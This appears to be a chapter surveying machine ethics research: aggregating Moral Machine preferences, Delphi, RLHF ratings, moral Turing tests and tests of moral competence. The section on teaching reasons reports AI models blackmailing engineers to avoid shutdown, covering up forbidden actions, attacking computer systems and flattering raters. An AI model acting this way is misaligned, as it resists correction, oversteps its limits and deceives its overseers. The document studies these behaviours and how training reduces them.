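Each x is a feature of the outcome and each β is the person's weight on it. As an invented example, suppose a woman gives 3 points for each child spared, 2 for each adult spared and 1.5 if the group is crossing legally. Sparing two adults who are crossing legally scores 5.5, and sparing an adult and a child who are jaywalking scores 5. The model converts the difference of 0.5 into a probability of about 69% that she spares the two adults.

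Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of all 1.3 million people. The car would use these averages to score each outcome and choose the one with the highest score, which takes almost no time. They intended this method only for cases where every technical way of avoiding an accident has failed and the law does not settle what the car should do.

To check the shortcut, the researchers compared its choices with the result of a vote among the individual models. The two agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% of cases with ten. This agreement shows that averaging loses little information, but not that the individual models were right. Each person had made only about 14 comparisons, and in a simulation with known true weights, even 30 comparisons per person were enough to find the right winner only 84.3% of the time.

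Following the majority's answer to each comparison can fail to give a consistent ranking, because a majority can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In an invented example of this, a car whose brakes have failed can hit a wall and kill the child inside, swerve and kill two elderly people crossing legally, or go straight and kill three jaywalking adults. One group of voters wants the fewest deaths. Another wants to protect pedestrians who obey the law, and thinks that passengers should bear more of the car's risks than those pedestrians do. The last group wants to protect the young.

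| Voters' main concern | Share of voters | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths | 40% | Wall | Swerve | Straight |
| The law | 35% | Straight | Wall | Swerve |
| The young | 25% | Swerve | Straight | Wall |

Seventy-five percent of voters prefer hitting the wall to swerving, 65% prefer swerving to going straight, and 60% prefer going straight to hitting the wall. These majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. If the car compared two options by majority vote and then compared the winner with the third, the third would always win.

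Averaging avoids the circle because every option gets a single number. Suppose each voter gives 2 points to the best option, 1 to the middle one and 0 to the worst. Hitting the wall then averages 1.15, going straight 0.95 and swerving 0.9, so the car hits the wall, although 60% of voters prefer going straight to hitting the wall. Suppose instead that the voters who want to protect the young feel twice as strongly and give 4, 2 and 0 points. Swerving rises to 1.4 and going straight to 1.2, while hitting the wall stays at 1.15, so the car swerves even though no voter has changed their ranking.

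Comparisons don't measure strength of feeling very well, which is a problem if people who feel more strongly should count for more. In the model that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted, someone who answers more consistently gets larger weights and therefore has more influence on the average. But people may answer consistently because they have strong convictions, or just because they follow a simple rule such as "always stay on course".

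Averaging can also give a minority less influence than its share of the population, especially when it disagrees strongly with the majority. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analysed a simplified population of two groups, with no disagreement within either group. They treated each group's weights as an arrow, with a wider angle between the arrows meaning more disagreement. If a minority of 30% is at a right angle to the majority, averaging decides about 26% of the disputed cases in its favour. At 150 degrees, that falls to about 12.5%.

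Each group can also try to shift the average by exaggerating its preferences. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can always counter a minority's exaggeration by reporting weights that produce the average the majority wants. In some cases the two sides never settle on fixed strategies, but whenever they do, the majority wins every dispute. Millions of strangers on a website probably couldn't coordinate this, but carmakers or pressure groups might if they knew that the answers would control real cars.

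Feffer and colleagues discuss an alternative called random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. It gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, and a 30% minority would win about 30% of disputes. But two cars in identical accidents might kill different people by chance, which would be hard to explain to the families.

Because preferences differ between cultural clusters, the choice of population also matters. A worldwide average would favour the young less than Latin American respondents do and more than Japanese respondents do. With national averages, a car would have to change its priorities when it crossed a border. Countries seem to differ more in how strong their preferences are than in which outcomes they prefer. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected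 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. They found the same general pattern of preferences everywhere, although its strength varied substantially. This variation matters when preferences conflict. Two countries may both prefer to save more people and younger people, but disagree about whether to save one child or two pensioners.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) objects to the whole procedure because it treats survey data as a proxy for moral facts.

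### Delphi

Delphi extended this approach from car accidents to everyday life. Liwei Jiang and colleagues, mostly at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, released it in 2021. They combined several existing datasets into one with 1.7 million annotations and trained a language model to predict them. A user typed a short description, and Delphi returned a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

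Delphi could take some account of context. It labelled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save your child as okay, and killing one to please your child as wrong. Human evaluators accepted up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3, a much larger language model that had no special training in moral judgement.

However, the test cases came from the same datasets as the training examples, and the public soon tried other kinds. Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy, and being straight as more morally acceptable than being gay. The first answer probably arose because phrases such as "if it makes everybody happy" usually made an action more acceptable in the training data, and few annotators had considered genocide with such a condition. The second more likely reflects prejudices in the text and judgements the model was trained on.

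In a critical response published the same year, Zeerak Talat and colleagues argued that averaging crowdworkers' opinions produces a majority view, which is not the same as an ethical one. They also objected to calling the system descriptive. Its builders may have meant to predict what people would say, but someone who types in a question and reads "it's wrong" receives a moral verdict.

Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype and that nobody should use it for moral advice. They argued that AI systems already make choices with moral consequences, so it isn't neutral to leave them without knowledge of moral norms. The later journal version, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, describes Delphi more narrowly as predicting the judgements of participants in the United States, and acknowledges the system's biases and limited cultural awareness. It also draws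 on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed starting from people's judgements about particular cases and working towards principles that explain them. Jiang and colleagues therefore suggest combining a system like Delphi with explicit principles that can correct it.

The reply is a better answer to the charge that Delphi speaks for everyone than to the charge that it gives verdicts. Delphi's users saw "it's wrong", which is a different statement from "most Americans we asked would call this wrong". The appeal to Rawls is reasonable, but he was interested in judgements that competent people make after careful thought, and crowdworkers paid to label short descriptions may not have thought carefully about them.

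### Ratings as rewards and as messages

Delphi only returned verdicts, while reinforcement learning from human feedback uses people's judgements to change how a language model behaves. In the usual version, a person reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. The difference between two scores predicts how often people prefer one answer to the other, using the same formula that gave the probability of pushing the man off the footbridge, with this difference in place of V. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the prediction is that people prefer A about 73% of the time. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

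These ratings mix moral judgements with other judgements, such as those about writing quality. Suppose someone asks for help secretly reading his girlfriend's messages. One answer politely refuses and explains why, and the other gives clumsy instructions. A rater who prefers the refusal may be objecting to the spying or to the clumsy writing, and the comparison doesn't record which. Training can also amplify the reward model's mistakes, because the language model learns to produce whatever the reward model overrates. For instance, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the language model may learn to flatter.

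It is also unclear what people mean by a rating. Mark Ho, Cushman and two colleagues (2019) tested whether people who teach with rewards and punishments intend them as quantities to maximise, as a reinforcement-learning agent assumes. In experiments that included training a virtual dog, participants mostly used rewards and punishments to communicate what the learner should do.

An example with invented numbers shows why the difference matters. A dog has to walk along a garden path to a door without stepping on the flowers. Its trainer gives 1 point for each step towards the door, takes away 1 point when the dog steps into the flowers, and gives 2 points when it comes back, because she is relieved. Stepping into the flowers and back earns the dog 1 point in total and leaves it where it started. A dog that maximised reward would therefore keep trampling the flowers and might never reach the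 door, whereas one that took her feedback as a message would understand that it should stay on the path.

A dog trainer can reasonably expect the dog to understand her messages, and an engineer is wrong to add them up as if they were rewards.

It is less clear how far this applies to language models. Fitting a reward model to comparisons treats people's choices as evidence of what they want, which is closer to interpreting a message than to adding up points, but the next stage treats the resulting scores as plain reward. Raters who compare two finished answers also don't usually watch the learner respond, whereas someone who trains a dog step by step does. The experiments are therefore a better guide to feedback in a long interaction, where "good" may mean only "better than last time".

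### Teaching verdicts or reasons

A language model can agree with its raters in ordinary conversations and still behave badly elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic reported that in a fictional scenario, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) traced this behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to gaps in their safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. In the scenario, the model was acting on its own with access to email.

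Kutasov and colleagues first tried training Claude Sonnet 4 on cases like those in the test. They generated about 10,000 examples in which an AI could have pursued its goal unethically but didn't. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with the model that scored answers in Anthropic's training from human feedback worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this model's scores were a poor guide to appropriate behaviour in such situations, so human ratings of one kind of case had not produced a reliable standard for another.

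Examples in which the AI also discussed its ethical reasons worked much better, reducing misbehaviour to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), misbehaviour fell to about 1%.

They then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice. These were much less like the test, in which the AI itself has to decide and act. Training on 3 million tokens of advice still improved the model's test results as much as training on the 85 million tokens of test-like cases. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader, automated audit of its behaviour. The introduction to *Teaching Claude Why* gives the resulting rate of misbehaviour as zero, though its more detailed comparisons imply about 1%.

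Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Kutasov and colleagues believe the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers. This fits the results, but rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways too, and the researchers acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

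This training also gets its moral judgements from a different source than the Moral Machine or Delphi. Anthropic wrote the constitution, and Claude wrote the cases and the answers, with no crowd voting on the dilemmas. This avoids majority cycles and hurried raters, but it gives one company far more influence over the result than any voter had over the Moral Machine's average.

Other evidence on how far such training carries over is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, which reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested a similar idea with less success. The researchers trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well and another on 230,000 about AIs that choose badly. The two models differed on multiple-choice questions close to the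 training material, but mostly showed no consistent difference in realistic conversations and tasks. Blackmail was one of the exceptions, where the model trained on good examples behaved better. OpenAI used different documents and left out the usual safety training, so the two results don't contradict each other. Neither experiment is much evidence about the advice data, which consisted of conversations rather than documents.

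Lindsey (2026), writing from within Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is more pessimistic overall. Lindsey reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Kutasov and colleagues studied a few kinds of misbehaviour, mostly in older and smaller models, and chose to write about methods that had generalised unusually well. Their result is good evidence that explaining a judgement can teach a model more than repeating the verdict, but Lindsey's account gives designers reason to doubt that the model will apply what it learned in every situation.

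## Testing whether an artificial agent responds to moral reasons

Anthropic's researchers could count how often a model resorted to blackmail, but they couldn't tell from a low count why it refrained. The model may respond to the reasons against blackmail, or it may have learned to behave well in situations that look like a blackmail test. Machine ethicists have been trying to distinguish these explanations for 25 years. They began by comparing machines' moral statements with people's.

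### The Moral Turing Test

In Alan Turing's test, a judge types questions to a hidden person and a hidden machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral version, in which the conversation is about right and wrong. They saw that a machine could fail this test by giving better answers than a person would, so they also described a comparative version. In that version, the judge decides whose answers are more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the person.

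In her 2020 proposal, Haas set the goal of passing the Moral Turing Test. The test suits her plan because it uses human conduct as the standard, so a designer doesn't first have to decide which ethical theory is correct. But a machine could pass and still be no fairer than people.

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, objected to judging machines by imitation at all. A machine can pass by deceiving the judge or by reasoning badly in a way that sounds human. It can also pass while behaving worse than it is able to. People forgive a busy nurse who forgets a promise to a patient, but a hospital robot that stores a perfect record of its promises has no such excuse. Arnold and Scheutz proposed verification instead, in which engineers design a system so that others can inspect the norms behind its decisions.

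Researchers didn't run a systematic test of this kind with a language model until much later. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages. Each pair explained why an action, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage and a philosophy undergraduate wrote the other. The researchers picked the best student answers from a class of 68 but used GPT-4's first attempt each time.

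Participants first compared the passages without being told that a machine had written any of them, and only seven guessed. They rated GPT-4's answers as more intelligent, rational, fair, trustworthy and virtuous than the student's, but not as more compassionate. Across the ten pairs, the typical participant chose GPT-4 three more times than the student for intelligence, but only one more time for virtue. The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair and asked participants to identify it. About 80% of participants got more than half of the pairs right, so GPT-4 failed the original test, although its earlier ratings meant that it passed the comparative one.

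Participants may have recognised GPT-4 by the quality of its answers, as Aharoni and colleagues suggest, but length was a simpler clue. GPT-4's passages averaged 405 characters against the students' 324, and 70% of participants mentioned length. In a later series of experiments at Google DeepMind, *A moral Turing test*, people again did better than chance at spotting the machine, but were right less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for human answers and favoured the machine's in especially difficult moral cases. However, they agreed less with any answer they believed came from an AI, whether or not it did, so their judgments partly reflected their attitudes to AI.

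The result of a comparative test also depends on how well the machine writes. Scientific American describes a comparison between a language model's advice and the *New York Times* column The Ethicist. One of the researchers, Terwiesch, says that the appeal of a model's moral advice is hard to separate from how the model delivers it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback has already trained many language models to produce answers that human judges like, so their success with another set of judges is weak evidence that they can tell right from wrong.

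### Raising the cost of helping

People can say they value fairness without sacrificing anything, so Crockett's volunteers had to give up real money to spare a stranger pain. Mao and colleagues applied a similar idea to artificial agents. They imagine a man who volunteers at a charity to impress a date. One could test his motives by sending the date to work elsewhere or making the shifts longer. If he leaves as soon as the date does, he probably wasn't volunteering to help the charity.

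Psychologists measure an animal's motivation by increasing the work it must do for each reward. A rat might have to press a lever twice for its first piece of food, then 4 times for the next, then 8, 16 and 32. The point at which it gives up, called the break point, indicates how hard the rat will work for the food.

Mao and colleagues built a small simulated world with fruit, a tall agent and a short agent. The design was inspired by experiments in which toddlers left a fun toy to help an adult. The tall agent can pick fruit from trees and shrubs and digest all of it. The short agent can reach only shrubs, fails 70% of the time when it grasps at fruit, and can digest only yellow fruit. The tall agent can't see which fruit is yellow, and the short agent can't see which plants are too tall for it. The researchers count an event as help when the short agent tries and fails to pick a yellow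 fruit, the tall agent picks it and drops it, and the short agent eats it.

The researchers put the yellow fruit at one end and the red fruit at the other, with a desert in between, so that helping would take time away from eating. The tall agent can't eat while it crosses the desert, so it loses more eating time on each trip when the desert is wider. During training, the desert was between 0 and 15 cells wide. In the test, it was up to 20 cells wide, so the agents faced some deserts wider than any they had seen in training. The researchers no longer updated the agents' networks during the test, so an agent could adjust only by using its memory of what had happened so far.

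The tall agent's reward combined the fruit it ate with the dislike of being ahead from Fehr and Schmidt's model:

reward = own fruit − β × max(own recent fruit − partner's recent fruit, 0)

A simplified calculation shows how β should affect the tall agent's willingness to help. Suppose the agent is well ahead, and delivering one fruit means giving up c fruits that it could have eaten in the meantime. Its own total falls by c, but its lead shrinks by c + 1, so helping is worthwhile if β(c + 1) is more than c. The agent should therefore stop helping when c reaches β / (1 − β), which has the same form as the price of a shock in Crockett's model. The researchers trained three tall agents. On this calculation, Agent A, with a β of 0.75, would give up as many as 3 fruits to deliver one. Agent B, with a β of 0.5, would give up 1, and Agent C, with a β of 0.25, only a third of one.

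The agents behaved roughly this way. Agent A helped more than Agent B as the desert grew, and Agent C stopped helping once helping required a greater sacrifice. The researchers had set each agent's β themselves, so the result suggests that whether an agent keeps helping as the sacrifice grows can show how strongly its reward favours its partner.

But persistence can also come from rigidity, as with the rat that kept pressing a lever for food it no longer wanted. An agent that carried yellow fruit across the desert whatever happened would have the highest break point. Mao and colleagues therefore call one agent's behaviour more moral than another's only if the first agent is less sensitive to cost when it helps and still responds sensibly to cost when nothing moral is at stake.

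The researchers tested only the first requirement and say that no conclusion about the agents' moral cognition follows yet. They doubt that removing the short agent would change how their agents behave. Agent A might still cross the desert and drop fruit with no one there to receive it.

An agent that met both requirements would not be generally rigid, but it could still be helping for a selfish reason. If a designer secretly gave a selfish agent 3 fruits for every delivery, it would have the same break point as Agent A and could still weigh losses sensibly elsewhere. The experimenter would have to guess what the hidden reward was and remove it to expose the agent, just as removing the responder's veto exposed the agent that was fair only to avoid refusal.

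Agent A's motive is also narrower than concern for the short agent. If the short agent had eaten more recently than Agent A but needed one more fruit to survive, Agent A's reward would give it no reason to help. The test can also make good people look bad, since a volunteer who leaves when the shifts double may have a sick child at home.

### Performance and competence

Haas, one of the researchers on the fruit experiment, later took up the same problem for language models. In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. They distinguish moral performance, or producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, or producing them because of morally relevant considerations.

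Suppose a program decides which hospital patients to treat first and nearly always agrees with experienced doctors. It might be responding to how ill the patients are, or it might have learned that doctors write longer notes about very ill patients and be sorting them by the length of the notes. Its performance would be equally good either way until the hospital switched to a shorter form. This is why Haas and colleagues think evidence of competence matters for predicting what a model will do and for deciding how far the public should trust it.

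They name three challenges to gathering such evidence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may reproduce moral reasoning from its training data without doing any itself. A language model has probably read the trolley problem thousands of times, along with what philosophers say about it, so a good answer is weak evidence of moral reasoning.

Moral multidimensionality means that a good decision depends on many considerations, some moral and some not, whose importance changes with the context. Joshua May, Haas's coauthor on this paper, told his university's magazine, UAB Reporter (2026), that lying to a spouse is usually wrong but is usually fine if it keeps a party a surprise, and that it makes no difference whether the lie happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

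Moral pluralism makes testing harder because cultures and professions disagree about morality, while a few companies supply models to much of the world. A model can also give answers from several incompatible moral outlooks, so one good answer may not reflect a stable position. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort.

One roadmap for testing moral competence combines adversarial tests, which can expose a model that only seems competent, with confirmatory tests, which can provide positive evidence of competence. In one adversarial case, a sperm donation within a family would make a man both the father and the half-brother of the same child. The case resembles incest, but nobody has sex with a relative. If a model calls the donation wrong for reasons that apply only to ordinary incest, it has probably matched the case to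 a familiar pattern.

The test is clever, but many people might fail it. People who condemned the brother and sister in Haidt's story also gave reasons that the story had ruled out. A machine that faithfully copied human valuation would presumably copy this habit, and might then pass a Moral Turing Test because of an answer that counts against its competence. Haas's 2020 and 2026 targets can therefore favor different designs.

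Other tests continue after the model's first answer. For example, an experimenter can argue against a correct answer and see whether the model abandons it. Many models tend to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which researchers call sycophancy. A competent model should change its answer in response to good reasons but not bad ones.

Haas and colleagues also propose asking a model to switch between ethical frameworks. According to Tech Edition's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics*, the model might have to reason from biomedical ethics in one case and from military rules of engagement in another. Success would show flexibility, but a model that was only good at imitating moral reasoning could also succeed. The result would be more convincing if the case were new and the two frameworks required different answers, because the model could not then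 copy either answer from its training data.

### What happens when the labels change

Changing the wording of a question is one of the simplest tests in the roadmap. Haas and colleagues cite research in which models gave very different, sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or reply briefly in their own words.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, tested how wording affects a model's answers. Takemoto had earlier given language models the Moral Machine's dilemmas about self-driving cars and reported that their preferences often resembled people's. Oh and Demberg repeated this with Llama 2 7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and got almost identical results. When they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the model's preferences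 reversed, because it now chose B almost every time it gave a valid answer.

A model that always chooses the same label shouldn't appear to have moral preferences. This one did, because Takemoto's software hadn't distributed the characters evenly between the two options. In dilemmas about age, choosing "Case 1" every time would have meant favouring the elderly about three-quarters of the time, so the model's apparent preference for the elderly was largely the result of its preference for one label.

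Oh and Demberg corrected the imbalance and tested four models on 16 versions of each dilemma. They swapped labels, reversed the order of the options, changed punctuation and made other small edits that left the dilemma itself the same.

| Model | Released | Same choice in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2023 | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 2023 | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 1.28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 12.61% |

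Oh and Demberg conclude that the models can't reason morally about such dilemmas. This seems right for the smallest models, but the largest did better than its score suggests. All 16 of its answers agreed in 1 dilemma in 8, whereas random choices would all agree in only about 1 in 33,000.

Llama 3.1 70B's inconsistency also depended on how the two groups in a dilemma differed. Oh and Demberg separately analyzed dilemmas in which the groups differed mainly in one respect, comparing the model's answers to three wordings at a time. The answers disagreed in 16% of cases on average when the choice was between humans and pets, and in 22% when it was between more lives and fewer. For men and women, the figure was 70%, close to the 75% expected from random answers.

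Inconsistent answers may be appropriate for a fair machine choosing between men and women. If the model has to choose and nothing morally relevant distinguishes the two options, something irrelevant has to decide the choice. A low consistency score therefore counts against a model only where it ought to have a preference. It ought to have one between people and pets, so disagreement in 16% of those choices is worrying in a system that might control a car.

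The models answered much more consistently when one option killed people and the other killed nobody. They could therefore follow the instructions, and their inconsistency in other cases came from weighing one death against another.

### Noticing what matters

The Moral Machine's questions also make the task easier for a model by listing exactly the facts that might matter. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, calls this moral packaging. The survey reviews 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. By its count, only one gave models a raw stream of information from which they had to pick out the moral details.

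| What the papers did | Number of papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated the model's verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Used a fixed set of cases | 66 | 96% |
| Compared answers with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Asked for a justification | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
| Tested whether the model picked out what matters | 23 | 33% |
| Tested whether it could tell when it needed more information | 3 | 4% |

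Fixed cases are a problem because they can end up in the training data of later models. Reference standards are also a problem when reasonable people disagree, because a defensible minority answer gets the same score as a foolish one. Only ten of the papers included a check of whether a verdict fell within the range of reasonable opinion.

The last row of the table may be the most important for machines that take actions. Suppose a manager tells an office assistant to cancel a colleague's building pass. The colleague may have resigned, or the manager may be retaliating against someone who reported fraud. A sensible person would ask why before cancelling it. Most tests can't reward a model for asking, because they accept only a verdict.

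Snoswell and two colleagues, who counted other people's tests for the survey, had all worked on a better one themselves. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) describes this test, which scored six leading models on whether they identified the morally relevant features of a case, gave them suitable weight, connected them to moral reasons, reached a coherent judgement and noticed missing information. The researchers compared the models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On standard cases, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. When the researchers buried the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than the ordinary people.

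This reversal supports the complaint that test cases make their moral features too obvious. A model may reason well about a conflict of interest once someone has pointed it out, but fail to spot one in a long chain of emails. The comparison also helps explain why GPT-4 impressed Aharoni's participants, since the moral features of every action they read about were already explicit.

Scoring such answers takes expert time, so researchers would like language models to score them. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) points out that this is circular, because a model scoring others on whether they identify morally relevant features must be able to identify those features itself. The paper instead proposes checking whether a model identifies the same features after a morally irrelevant change, which doesn't require anyone to decide which features are correct.

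A model's answers can stay the same under irrelevant changes and still be wrong. A model that answered "someone might get hurt" to every case, for example, would never be affected by such changes. Researchers therefore also need to test changes that should matter. In a case where someone poisons a friend's coffee, a model that responds to moral reasons should change its answer if the poison is replaced with sugar that everyone knows is sugar, but not if the coffee is replaced with tea.

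### What behaviour can establish

Failures in these tests are easier to interpret than successes. If swapping two labels reverses a model's choice about whom to kill, the choice depended on more than the people in the dilemma. A model that passes may have responded to the right considerations or to something that happened to accompany them in every case tested. More varied tests rule out more of these alternatives, but they can't cover every case.

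Mao and colleagues point out that nobody can see a human volunteer's intentions either, and everyone judges them by what he does. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks behaviour can never be evidence of a motive. However, observers also know a lot about what usually motivates people, and the volunteer hasn't read every published test of his character. A language model may have been trained on all of those tests, so its behaviour in a familiar one deserves less trust.

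Arnold and Scheutz propose inspecting the system instead, which avoids this problem for a robot whose engineers wrote its norms down. Inspecting a neural network is much harder. Mao and colleagues note that even someone with access to all the numbers inside most modern agents would struggle to interpret how they make decisions. A model's written reasoning is easier to read, but it may not accurately record how the model reached its answer.

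Some writers would require more of a model than any of these tests could establish. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) observes that if moral competence requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, current language models don't have it. Haas and colleagues' definition requires only that a model produce its answers because of the relevant considerations. Behavioural tests can provide evidence of that, but they don't settle whether the model cares about anyone. May thinks current systems lack moral competence but future ones might have it.

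A model can also show good moral understanding in its answers and then fail to act on it. Snoswell and colleagues think that current models understand morality far better than they act on it. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *Agent-ValueBench* that models' answers are a poor guide to their actions. They gave four models, including GPT-5.4, the same value conflicts both as multiple-choice questions and as tasks to carry out with software tools, and the models' priorities differed strikingly between the two.

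Dong and colleagues also ran 14 models through simulated tasks and found that the models ranked values in much the same way. On a list of everyday values, all 14 ranked privacy last or second to last. These rankings show what a model favours, but not whether it had a good reason in a given case. The rankings changed with the software that connected the model to its tools, so a test of the model alone may not predict what a finished product will do.

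The newest models in that study date from early 2026, and those Oh and Demberg tested on reworded dilemmas date from 2023 and 2024. Models released in late 2026 may well answer more consistently when someone changes a label. A hospital that wanted to use one to help allocate organs would still have to test it in the hospital's own software, with patient records that don't mark which facts matter.

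## Whether human moral evaluation should guide machine behaviour

Even if a hospital's triage program passed all these tests and weighed patients' claims much as thoughtful nurses do, the hospital would still need a reason to let the program decide. The Schwartz Reisman Institute distinguishes whether artificial agents can have moral cognition from whether designers should build morality into them. Some philosophers think designers shouldn't.

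### Whether to build moral machines at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examine the reasons machine ethicists have given for building moral machines and argue that each one fails. They want a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics until someone finds a better justification, though academics could continue studying the subject.

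Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reject the claim that only a robot able to recognise and resolve moral problems will reliably avoid harm in places where it could hurt people. They answer that engineers have always dealt with dangerous machines in other ways, such as putting guards on lawn mowers and sensors on lift doors. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, can affect whether someone survives, but it only advises the operator. If a machine is too complex to predict, people can restrict where they use it. Nobody knows which move the program AlphaGo will make next, but this is harmless because AlphaGo only plays the board game Go.

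Formosa and Ryan give the fullest reply in *Making Moral Machines*. They agree that a toaster needs no ethics, but describe situations in which safety is not enough. A robot designed only to avoid causing harm won't pull someone out of a river. A robotic triage nurse short of medicine has to put one patient's safety ahead of another's. A care robot designed only for safety would press a patient to take every pill, even if she had decided to refuse. A person could sometimes step in and decide, but a self-driving car about to crash has no time to ask.

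Robbins has since suggested "enveloping" such machines. A dishwasher works inside a box, so it can't hit anyone. In the same way, self-driving cars could have zones of their own, without pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that everyone outside the zones would then be exposed to human drivers, who are more dangerous than self-driving cars, and that a car inside a zone could still break down in front of another.

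Cases such as driverless cars and hospital triage show that somebody has to make a moral choice, but not always that the machine has to make it. Engineers could decide in advance that a car brakes hard and stays in its lane, and a hospital could write down its triage rules. Deciding in advance gets harder as a machine meets more unforeseen situations, so the case for moral reasoning is stronger for a home-care robot than for a lift. Either way, designers have to decide what counts as harm and whose safety comes first, so banning moral machines wouldn't spare them the choice of a moral standard. Companies already sell language models trained on written moral principles, so a moratorium that covered software would mean withdrawing products.

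Other critics doubt that such machines could be moral at all. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that a robot following an algorithm can choose the means to its goal but not the goal itself. They also reject the idea that moral machines are inevitable, by analogy with nuclear weapons: a government that owns them has no duty to use them or to invent better ones. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles* argues that artificial agents lack the experience through which a virtuous person perceives reasons, so even if they behaved faultlessly, they wouldn't be acting for the right reasons. If these critics are right, buyers may wrongly conclude that a "moral" robot cares about them. But a triage program with no inner life still puts some patients ahead of others, so the question of how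 it should rank them remains.

### The case for starting from people's evaluations

Haas reasons that if people make moral evaluations through something like reward and value, and engineers already build agents with rewards and values, then engineers can use what psychologists discover, which would make the translation problem easier than people had thought. The John Templeton Foundation describes a project with a similar aim but different mathematics. The project's researchers want to describe human moral reasoning as "algorithmic moral grammars", learned from audio journals, questionnaires and decisions in hundreds of moral situations, and to use these grammars to evaluate, compare and steer language models.

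If "reward" turns out to mean different things in people and in programs, Haas could answer that a shared vocabulary at least makes the mismatch easier to find. But even a perfect translation between human and machine terms would only show designers how to copy human values. It would work equally well for the values of a gang of extortionists, so designers need a separate argument for copying human values at all.

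One argument for using human moral evaluation is that no ethical theory is generally accepted, and a machine that serves the public shouldn't depend on a theory that many of its users reject. On this view, designers should begin with how people actually make moral evaluations. Tennant and colleagues warn that defining constraints on AI according to any one type of morality is extremely hard and can be risky. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* goes further and proposes an agent that makes as few ethical assumptions as possible. The agent would learn to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral from data on how people typically behave.

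A designer who treats typical behaviour as right makes a large ethical assumption, since people typically exaggerate on their CVs and drive a little over the speed limit. Choosing whose judgements to collect and how to combine them isn't neutral either. Formosa and Ryan add that people who disagree about theory still agree about a great deal. Every plausible theory condemns killing people for fun, and doctors share broad principles of medical ethics. Designers can also draw on several theories at once. *Combining Normative Ethics Principles to Learn Prosocial Behaviour* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2025) presents a method that uses multiple principles to encourage learning agents to cooperate. Observed evaluation still seems less partisan than any single theory, which is a reason to check a machine's principles against what people think, but a weaker reason to do without principles.

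A third argument is that a machine that evaluates things as people do should be easier for them to trust, because people more easily trust someone whose conduct they can predict, and they can best predict conduct that resembles their own. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that people rely on machines rather than trust them, since a kettle that fails can disappoint us but can't betray us as a friend can. They also find it inconsistent to argue that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and then expect people to trust them.

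Formosa and Ryan accept part of this. An ordinary bomb is predictable, but a weapon with ethical constraints might not go off if it detects a child. They think people could still trust such a weapon by understanding the principles it acts on. Even so, a care robot might, for moral reasons, deceive a patient with dementia to get her to take her medicine. The premise about resemblance is doubtful too, since people often apply different standards to machines than to humans. A machine with familiar manners could also win more trust than it deserves. The public may accept things that are still unacceptable, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins say of phones that track their owners.

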